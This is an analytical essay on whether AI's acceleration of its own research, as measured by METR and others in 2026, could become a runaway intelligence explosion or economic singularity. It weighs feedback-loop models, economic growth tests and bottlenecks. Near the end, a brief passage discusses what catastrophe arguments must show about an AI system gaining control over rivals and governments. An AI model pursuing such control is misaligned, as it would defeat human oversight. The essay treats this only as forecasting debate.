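METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

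Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which one would need to improve the calibration. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which may well be true, and METR kept control of its own conclusions. Still, the attribution to AI depends on the judgment of a few people who saw the data and did not all agree.

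### Other explanations for the speedup

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous author's page of short posts, gives the most serious alternative explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. AI was not yet good enough at programming to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same training method on a large scale a year after OpenAI did. Each company would then have sped up once, and the speedups would not yet have compounded.

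An earlier analysis by Epoch AI supports the first part of this account. Capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures, and reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. The explanation also fits METR's lower figure for all developers, because when one company catches up, the industry as a whole accelerates less than that company does. The explanation does not account for reports from Anthropic staff that AI lets them test many more ideas, but people can test more ideas without making better models.

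The new pace might also partly reflect a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If we count only the public models, the jump alone might explain the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out this explanation, and METR also found a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone.

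Progress at Anthropic has therefore likely accelerated, and AI probably caused some of the acceleration. It is unclear whether AI caused most of it, because a change in training methods would produce much the same graph.

### Time horizons and research judgment

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for models that anyone can use. It found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried METR's coding and optimization tasks. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

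A doubling every 3.6 months is growth of about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, also reported tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. No such drop has appeared, which counts against repeated predictions of a slowdown. But the percentage growth rate has not risen during 2026 either, although AI has been doing more and more of the research. METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, so they are only roughly comparable.

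Time horizons mostly measure whether AI can carry out research that someone else has defined. In its 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was much worse at choosing goals. This gap has been closing. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for its 2025 models.

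The TasteVal results from October, in which Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, support the same conclusion. This skill may strengthen the feedback loop more than faster programming does, because a model that learns twice as much from each experiment eases the shortage of chips, while one that only writes code faster makes it worse. If the skill carries over to large training runs, each point of capability should raise research effort by more than it did in the calibration.

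### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer and novelist Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself. In the calibration, less than twice its current strength would be enough.

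Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to the same model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the difference comes from the inputs, not the theory. Cunningham and colleagues used the most generous productivity figure, the fourfold gain, and treated it as a gain in all research effort to show that the loop fell short even then. The gap grows quickly with more cautious inputs. The table keeps the rest of the calibration and, except in the first row, counts labor as 55 percent of research effort, as in Kwa's calculation.

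| Gain in researchers' productivity | Gain in research effort | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, counted as research effort as a whole | 4.0 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.7 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| 2 (top of METR's survey range) | 1.5 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 1.4 (bottom of METR's survey range) | 1.2 | 0.08 | 13 |

Believable productivity figures for the first half of 2026 therefore give a gap of five to ten, which is a better estimate for that period than the 1.8 in the first row. The gap also depends on the return to research being 1. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, the return is about 2.1 and every number in the last column falls by about half.

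Naam's estimate is also dated in another respect. In a section of the September essay, Naam argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment came out less than six weeks later. Naam had allowed for such a surprise, pointing out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Cotra's case that it may already compound

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument works backward from the doubling to how much AI must be helping researchers:

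1. Capability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used for training. Since growth in computing power did not speed up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for doubt about AI's share of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Discovering better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
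3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speedup at about tenfold.

In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figure's closeness to Cotra's tenfold estimate is weaker support than it seems, because people overestimate such gains and Cotra's range is wide.

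Cotra reasons that if researchers can already do a year's work in about a month, better models should soon let them do it in less time, which would bring still better models. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra presents this as what the trend would imply if the acceleration compounds, which is the main open question.

The third step shows why compounding is not automatic. If AI's help has to grow just to keep the pace constant, a tenfold speedup today is weak evidence about whether tomorrow's will be large enough to raise the pace again. Applying the calibration to Cotra's figures gives a loop strength below 0.5. If labor and experiments are equally important, a tenfold speedup of labor raises research effort by the square root of ten, or 3.2 times. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 required roughly a tenfold rise in effort, and the models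 Anthropic was using by October were stronger still, so they required a larger rise.

This does not refute Cotra, since it is an average from early 2025 onward and the latest models may be adding more. If the return to research is 2.1, the same figures put the loop almost exactly at the threshold. But it does show that progress can double and researchers can speed up tenfold without a runaway.

### What counts against the skeptics

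Several skeptical expectations have nonetheless failed. If METR is even roughly right, AI now contributes enough to its own development for the loop to matter, which one could reasonably deny until 2025. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In August 2025, experts in a METR forecasting study gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, forecasters with exceptional records, gave 8 percent. Progress has not tripled, but a doubling within about a year makes their odds look too low.

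The evidence also weakens the claim that a bottleneck will soon stop the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The details are redacted, and a year is a short time for limits on power stations and chip factories to have an effect. Even so, METR's staff had talked to the people who would notice a chip shortage first, so skeptics who rely on bottlenecks now have to say which one will slow progress and when.

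### Why a doubled pace is not yet a runaway

A loop can speed up progress a great deal without running away. Suppose that growth in staff and chips would by itself improve algorithms at a certain rate, and that the loop has a strength of 0.5, so each gain leads to a further gain half as large. The effects add up to twice the original rate:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

Progress then settles at the doubled rate for as long as companies keep adding staff and chips as before, and would slow down if they stopped. A loop only half as strong as a runaway requires should therefore roughly double the rate of progress, and that strength is close to the calibration's result.

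The same sum should worry skeptics, because each increase in the loop's strength speeds up progress more than the last. Strengthening the loop from 0 to 0.5 would eventually double the pace. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 would multiply it by another five, making progress ten times as fast as with no loop. At a strength of 1, the sum has no limit. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger.

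On Epoch's index, a straight line means exponential growth in effective computing power. METR's main result is that Anthropic's scores followed one straight line until October 2025 and a steeper one afterward, which means faster exponential growth. In a runaway, the line would keep getting steeper, but a year of scores from a few models is too little to show whether it is doing so. Even if it were, part of any further steepening would come from the people Anthropic hired and the chips it added throughout that year. Nobody has yet observed how fast AI improves when the AI gets better but the staff and chips stay the same.

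## Fast progress without a runaway

A doubled pace of progress is consistent with several futures, only one of which is a runaway. The table compares five, using invented numbers. It measures progress in years at the old pace, so "ten years of progress" means the progress that used to take ten years. All five paths start with 1, 2, 4 and 8 years of progress in the first four years.

| Path | Progress in each of years 5 to 10 | Total after ten years |
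|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that holds | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 75 |
| Speed-up that fizzles out | 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25 |
| Chain of S-curves | 4, 2, 4, 8, 4, 2 | 39 |
| Ord's phases | 10, 10, 10, 5, 1, 0 | 51 |
| Runaway | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 | 1,023 |

Even the weakest of these paths would be historic. A technology that had been doubling every two years would normally improve 32-fold in ten years. It would improve about 5,800-fold if the speed-up fizzles out, and nearly 200 billion-fold if the speed-up holds.

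A speed-up lasts if AI makes research faster until something else limits the pace, such as the number of experiments companies can run. It fades if the feedback loop in AI research is too weak to sustain itself and companies stop adding staff and chips.

Kurzweil himself describes computing as a chain of S-curves, and the description also fits recent AI fairly well. Developers first made large gains by training bigger models on more text, and then by using trial and error to train models to reason. The pace of progress along such a chain depends on when somebody finds the next method. In the table, progress per year goes from 2 to 4 to 8 between years 6 and 8, and anyone who saw only those three years could mistake them for the start of a runaway.

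### Ord's four phases

Ord considers a path with four phases quite plausible:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round of improvement. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter. AI improves exponentially again, but at a machine's pace.
4. Improvements run out and progress levels off.

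The second phase would look like a runaway while it lasted. Ord notes that the growth rate would rise more slowly toward the end, which might give observers some warning that the phase was ending.

Ord lists several things that could stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, where people often assume it would end. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Developers may lack data on skills that people cannot put into words. The process could also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and progress could level off well before machines come close to perfect reasoning.

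Kurzweil's forecast does not strictly require a runaway, so none of this refutes it. The millionfold increase he expects takes twenty doublings, or forty years at one doubling every two years. If the speed-up holds, or if AI follows Ord's phases in the table, that much progress arrives in the seventh year. Critics therefore also need to ask how much a huge improvement in AI would change the rest of the world.

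### The proofs of late 2026

AI's progress is clearest in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians solved one in the next 26 years, and AI then helped to solve two within eleven weeks. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

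The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof-checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that are formally proven never to accept a false one.

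These results are strong evidence against the prediction that AI would stall before it could do important mathematics. But they show how capable AI was in 2026, and the five paths differ in how its growth rate changes after that. Machines could prove the Riemann hypothesis in year four on any of the five, so even that proof wouldn't show which path AI was following.

AI can suddenly solve many problems while improving at a constant rate, so a burst of solutions does not show that its progress is accelerating. Suppose mathematicians have 1,000 open problems with difficulties spread between 50 and 60, and AI's ability, measured on the same scale, starts at zero and rises one point a month. It solves nothing for fifty months and then solves all 1,000 in the next ten. After that, the number of new solutions drops until people think of harder problems.

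The most famous result also took a lot of human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians may need years to extract its ideas. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answers.

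### Whether discoveries are coming faster

Counting all discoveries would be better than listing famous ones. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) searches many public records for a change in pace around January 2026.

| Record | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL (encryption software) | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in cURL (a file-transfer tool) | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
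| Security flaws in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Problems solved on a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green | Just under 2 a year | At least 3 by August, one of them only in part |
| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | No acceleration |

METR concluded that people were finding security flaws much faster and that mathematics had probably sped up somewhat, but it found no clear acceleration in optimization, which includes making algorithms more efficient.

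The rise in security flaws may partly reflect a backlog, as in the example of the 1,000 problems. Old software contains many flaws that nobody had time to look for, and companies are now spending heavily to find them. METR also cites figures showing that the number of newly recorded flaws rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10 percent. That gap may narrow, since attackers can take months or years to use a flaw.

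Paper counts are even harder to interpret. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on a large preprint server did not seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more coauthors.

Optimization matters most for a runaway, because the loop depends on better algorithms. METR calls the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", given how many successes companies have announced. One explanation is that companies keep their best algorithms secret, which would fit METR's later finding that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled. Another is that people have hardly used AI on some of these problems. A language model is credited in only one accepted change to Stockfish, so the chess record is weak evidence of what AI could achieve there. The study also came too early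 to include the autumn's proofs and the new 3SUM algorithm, though that algorithm would not make any real program faster.

### Baumol's effect

Even a runaway in AI research could leave the wider economy growing slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in most jobs. AI that improves its own algorithms could speed up progress in the narrow capabilities without doing much for the broad ones.

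The economist William Baumol described a more general obstacle in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker now produces far more than before. Musicians' pay has to rise along with factory pay to attract people to the profession, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people want both, a growing share of their spending goes to the sectors that improve slowly.

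Suppose an economy has 100 workers who produce software and nursing care, and people always want equal amounts of each. At first, 50 workers make 50 units of software and the other 50 provide 50 units of care. If AI makes programmers ten times as productive, nine are enough, and the other 91 workers can provide care. Output of both rises to about 91 units. If programmers become a thousand times as productive, output rises to 99.9 units. However good the software tools get, output can never more than double, and nearly everyone ends up working in nursing care, where productivity has not improved.

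Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017). In their model, the economy consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and machines take over more of them every year. Each automated task becomes cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it. This can offset the growing number of automated tasks, so growth stays steady and workers keep a large share of income even when machines do most of the tasks. Essential work that is hard to improve limits how fast the economy grows.

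Farming is a good precedent for fast progress without a runaway. About 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. Machines made farm work enormously more productive, but people did not want that much more food, so farming shrank to about 1 percent of the economy.

Aghion and his coauthors do not rule out a singularity. If machines can do every task, no slow sector remains to hold the economy back. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that the outcome in the simplest version of the model then depends on one number, which works like the exponent in the power law for self-improvement.

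### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus made this question testable. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth keep accelerating. Whether this can happen depends on how easily information can replace everything else. In a revised version, Nordhaus (2017) writes, "Consumers may love their iPhones, but they cannot eat the electronic output."

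Nordhaus first tested whether Americans' spending was shifting toward the products that improve fastest, which would raise overall growth. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol expected, but this slowed the growth of consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Baumol's effect has therefore been small, and the critics' argument requires it to become much stronger if AI makes some sectors improve far faster than others.

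He then modeled production. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes information capital (computers and software) 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and this capital is 1.25. The economy looks fairly normal for decades, and then growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Technology improves at the same rate throughout, but growth accelerates because capital gradually replaces labor and produces more capital.

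This kind of model predicts six changes that should show up in economic statistics. Nordhaus compared them with American data up to about 2014.

| Prediction | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | An average of 1.3 percent a year since 1949, with no acceleration | Failed |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | A rise of almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed |
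| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | Their relative price fell 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, then 0.5 percent | Failed |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Failed |
| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Software rose from 0.7 percent of private capital in 1990 to 1.6 percent in 2012 | Passed |
| Wages grow ever faster | They did not | Failed |

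Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that in the four failed tests, the best estimates have the opposite sign from the one predicted. The two successful tests were also a long way from a singularity. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100.

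These tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by 2014, but weak evidence about AI, because the AI systems that might cause one hardly existed then. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests with 12 indicators for the United States. On 1 July 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

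The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of business capital that consists of software and research, were both rising long before modern AI. The Lab compares each indicator with a forecast that stays close to its 2010 level, so an old upward trend can count as strong evidence merely by continuing. The Lab also dropped the test of whether capital grows faster than output, because advanced automation might eventually make each unit of capital produce more. That test's result, one of the four failures in Nordhaus's table, may therefore not have been a failure.

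Growth and productivity, the most direct indicators, were both neutral. Since the late 1990s, American output has grown by roughly 2.5 percent a year and output per hour worked by roughly 2 percent. Neither had clearly departed from that pace by July. World output grows by about 3 percent a year.

These figures miss some of the benefits of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. GDP does not count this value, but the amount equals only about half a percent of American GDP. The report finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but calls the evidence for the whole economy "early and mixed".

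### How quickly people adopt AI

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an explanation for this gap in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the time people and organizations take to adopt the products and change how they work.

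Electric motors are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a technology whose benefits came slowly. When factory owners first bought them, many replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. That took about forty years, because it required new buildings, new training and new ways of managing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and longer ones in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require evidence of safety.

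In a survey reported in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a net 4 percent of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years, which fits this view. But this figure leaves out firms that already use AI and plan to use much more of it, and that increase could matter more. Firms may also be poor at predicting how they will use systems that do not exist yet.

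The comparison with electricity is limited because factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use it, while an AI system that can use ordinary software and follow instructions could start work much as a new employee does. Slow adoption elsewhere would also hardly affect the feedback loop within AI research, because AI companies use their own new models before anyone else can. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore explains why growth remains normal much better than it shows that AI itself cannot run away.

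The argument also depends on people staying in charge of the work. A firm that takes years to reorganize may lose its customers to a new one that used AI from the start. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, broadly agrees with skeptics such as Narayanan but finds none of their arguments conclusive. He thinks they show at most that change will be slower, more gradual and more uneven than believers in imminent superintelligence expect.

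### The case for explosive growth

A growth rate of 2 or 3 percent feels normal only because it has lasted for a few generations. For most of the past ten thousand years, the world economy grew by less than 0.1 percent a year. It grew by between 1 and 2 percent a year in much of the nineteenth century and by almost 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973. Someone in 1700 who relied on the historical average would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution.

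In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation based on the loop behind von Foerster's population formula, in which more people make more inventions and those inventions support more people. Using estimates that go back a million years, Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth.

Kremer also tested whether larger populations invent more. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If the hypothesis is right, the largest region should have advanced the most by 1500. The regions ranked as expected, with Eurasia and Africa first, the Americas second, Australia third and Tasmania last. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to one data series, although there are only a few regions and they differed in many other ways,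 such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

In 2020 the researcher David Roodman fitted a more flexible model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible dates for infinite output instead of one. In half of its simulations, output becomes infinite by 2047, two years after Kurzweil's date. Roodman did not expect infinite output and took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods. Growth has slowed since about 1970, which weakens the forecast. In the model, this slowdown is a temporary effect of random shocks, but if it reflects a lasting change, the projected date is decades later.

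There is good reason to think so, because Kremer's loop broke when birth rates fell. Advocates of explosive growth reply that AI could repair it. Companies can build more AI workers whenever they have the money, so extra output could again produce extra researchers. A similar loop seems to have operated for thousands of years, which makes this one easier to believe but does not show that it will happen.

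Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30 percent a year, in "Explosive growth from AI automation" (2023). At that rate the economy would double in less than three years. They took this possibility seriously mainly because labor is the one major input that investors cannot simply buy more of, and AI that can replace human workers would remove that limit. They examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can do most human work, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

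Explosive growth in this sense does not require a runaway. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, even if they did no research. Suppose machines produce goods worth half their cost each year, after repairs, and their owners spend 60 percent of this on more machines. The stock of machines then grows by 30 percent a year. Growth would be ten times as fast as now, but it would stay at that rate unless technology also improved.

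Davidson and colleagues add research to the model. AI can help produce ordinary goods, improve AI software and design better chips, and the extra output pays for more chips on which to run more AI. These loops reinforce one another, so none has to be strong enough to run away alone. Davidson and colleagues calculate, using earlier estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough to make growth explosive. Automating chip research contributes most, because ideas there have become harder to find relatively slowly. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods.

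The 13 percent figure depends on an assumption that rules out Baumol's effect. Davidson and colleagues use a standard formula in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. In the software and care example, the value of total output would then rise about 32-fold when programmers become a thousand times as productive, but it would only double if people insisted on equal amounts of both. They acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks important. They show that explosive growth remains possible, but only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to make up for the bottlenecks.

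Bottlenecks seem to have limited growth in the past. Machines have taken over much more than 13 percent of the work that Americans did in 1900, yet economic growth did not explode. The comparison with AI is imperfect because tractors and assembly lines did not design better versions of themselves. Still, it suggests that automation can leave growth almost unchanged if it is slow enough for people to move into other work.

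The timing is also very uncertain. In one rough calculation that ignores bottlenecks, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with a small part of everything else, could produce a singularity within six years. If the loops are barely above the threshold, the singularity could take many decades.

In this model, growth figures would give little warning of an explosion, because the effect of automation rises so steeply. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent is enough for an explosion. American growth had not doubled by July 2026, though automation that has already happened might take years to affect it.

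## What a convincing argument would have to establish

Economic statistics might give little warning of an explosion, so the argument for expecting one has to be judged by its premises. There are six, leading from AI that helps to build better AI to a world changed beyond recognition.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A defined quantity accelerates on a defensible scale | Measures built in different ways show the same acceleration | The acceleration disappears on an equally natural scale |
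| AI can improve AI without human labor | AI takes a new model from first idea to finished training as well and as cheaply as a human team | Progress drops sharply when people step back |
| Returns stay above the threshold for several orders of magnitude | With staff and chips fixed, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last | With staff and chips fixed, doublings take longer and longer |
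| Generation times keep falling | Each new system starts speeding up research sooner than its predecessor did | Generation times stop falling at some number of weeks or months |
| Every scarce input has a substitute | Teams with better AI keep up with teams that have more chips | Better AI adds little unless teams also get more chips or data |
| Gains in AI research carry over to the wider world | AI also gets better at work that no computer can check | Gains stay in programming, mathematics and similar fields |

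The premise about human labor gets the most attention. Cunningham and colleagues consider it true once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, even if companies still employ people. They cite a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast, if correct, would establish only one of the six premises.

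People disagree about how long high returns must last. In the comments on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, a reader asks why an explosion would need more than a few days. Thorstad replies that acceleration that soon stops would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Both have a point, because the test is how far capability rises, not how many days it takes, so a millionfold rise in a week would be sustained in the relevant sense.

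Nobody knows how much more efficient AI software can become. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that once AI has automated AI research, software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at a recent pace of about tenfold a year. These figures are inputs to a simulation, so they aren't evidence that software can improve that much. Better evidence would come from working out how close individual algorithms are to the best possible versions.

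The premises about returns and scarce inputs also depend on each other. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that researchers estimated the returns to AI research, λ/β, while computing power was growing quickly. In a simple economic formula, with computing power fixed, the condition for a runaway becomes:

(1 − ε) × λ/β > 1

Here ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when computing power for experiments rises by 1 percent. Ho and Whitfill put ε at about two thirds, so λ/β would have to exceed 3 instead of 1. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which is disputed. Still, it shows that an estimate of λ/β slightly above 1 would not establish a runaway on a fixed stock of chips.

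The last premise, transfer, can fail even if all the others hold. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, suppose the feedback loop has a total strength of 1.2, so algorithmic progress keeps accelerating, but each 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes further improvements 0.3 percent less effective at raising broad capabilities. Broad capabilities then behave as if the total were 0.9, and their growth slows. Transfer could also strengthen suddenly. For example, an AI system that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn new skills from very few examples.

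### What each conclusion needs

The three outcomes that people worry about or hope for need different premises.

| Premise | Mathematical singularity | Kurzweil-type singularity | Dangerous speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible scale | Yes, and one with no ceiling | Yes | No |
| No human labor | Yes | No | No |
| Sustained returns | Gains that add up to infinity | Enough for about twenty doublings | No |
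| Falling generation times | Yes, toward zero | Only short enough to fit those doublings in | No |
| Substitutes for scarce inputs | Yes, without limit | Substitutes or enough new supply | Enough for a temporary speed-up |
| Transfer to the wider world | No | Yes | Only in fields where AI can do harm |

A mathematical singularity requires improvement to continue without human labor, because people take time and any minimum time per round of improvement prevents one. It does not require progress to transfer to other fields, since a narrow measure could reach infinity while the rest of the world hardly changed. Kurzweil's forecast, by contrast, allows people to keep working alongside the machines and investors to keep paying for more chips, but it requires enormous advances in medicine, manufacturing and brain implants by 2045.

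A dangerous speed-up requires much less than a singularity. Ord's tenfold speed-up of AI research doesn't depend on an agreed scale of intelligence, because on any scale AI would reach next decade's level next year. A company three months ahead of a rival would be ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the one before, so society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. Bottlenecks offer only partial protection. Even if they capped software progress at about 30 times its present speed, which is Forethought's result for one plausible degree of substitution, AI could make more than two years of progress, at today's pace, every month.

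The speed-up argument does need a premise missing from the table, which is that safety research, laws and institutions do not speed up equally. The worst outcomes require further argument. Thorstad notes that writers who predict a catastrophe for humanity without a singularity have to show how an AI system could gain control even though rivals and governments would have time to react. They also have to show that the system would be powerful enough to destroy humanity or permanently end its prospects, and that people need to act now. These are reasonable demands for a claim about human extinction. Predicting a wave of cyberattacks or a collapse in some kinds of employment would require much less argument.

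### Who has to prove what

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on advocates of the singularity, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, which is the probability a person would give it before looking at the specific evidence. Showing that hyperbolic growth is physically possible, or offering a few suggestive considerations, is not enough to make such a claim credible.

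The principle follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose some evidence is 20 times as likely if a runaway is coming as if one is not. Someone who started at 1 percent should move to about 17 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent should move to about 69 percent, even if they agree completely about the evidence.

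AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis barely changes the relative odds of runaway progress and fast, steady progress, since either could have produced it. Advocates of a singularity need evidence that would be unlikely without runaway progress, such as progress that keeps accelerating without new staff or chips.

A commenter on *Summary* replies to Thorstad that the prior is not so low, because world economic growth has been roughly hyperbolic over the very long run and expecting that pattern to continue is not extraordinary. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats today's growth rate as fixed, but it is a weaker reason to expect a runaway, because the feedback loop behind the old pattern no longer operates. The same commenter suggests a more modest claim, that AI could supply vastly more intellectual labor than people do, whether or not it became vastly more intelligent. That claim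 deserves a higher prior, and it is enough for many practical purposes.

Williams accepts the principle about extraordinary claims but worries about how skeptics use it. He defends what he calls responsible skepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and does not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. He doubts the view that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterward. His doubts concern only the speed and scale of these changes, not their direction.

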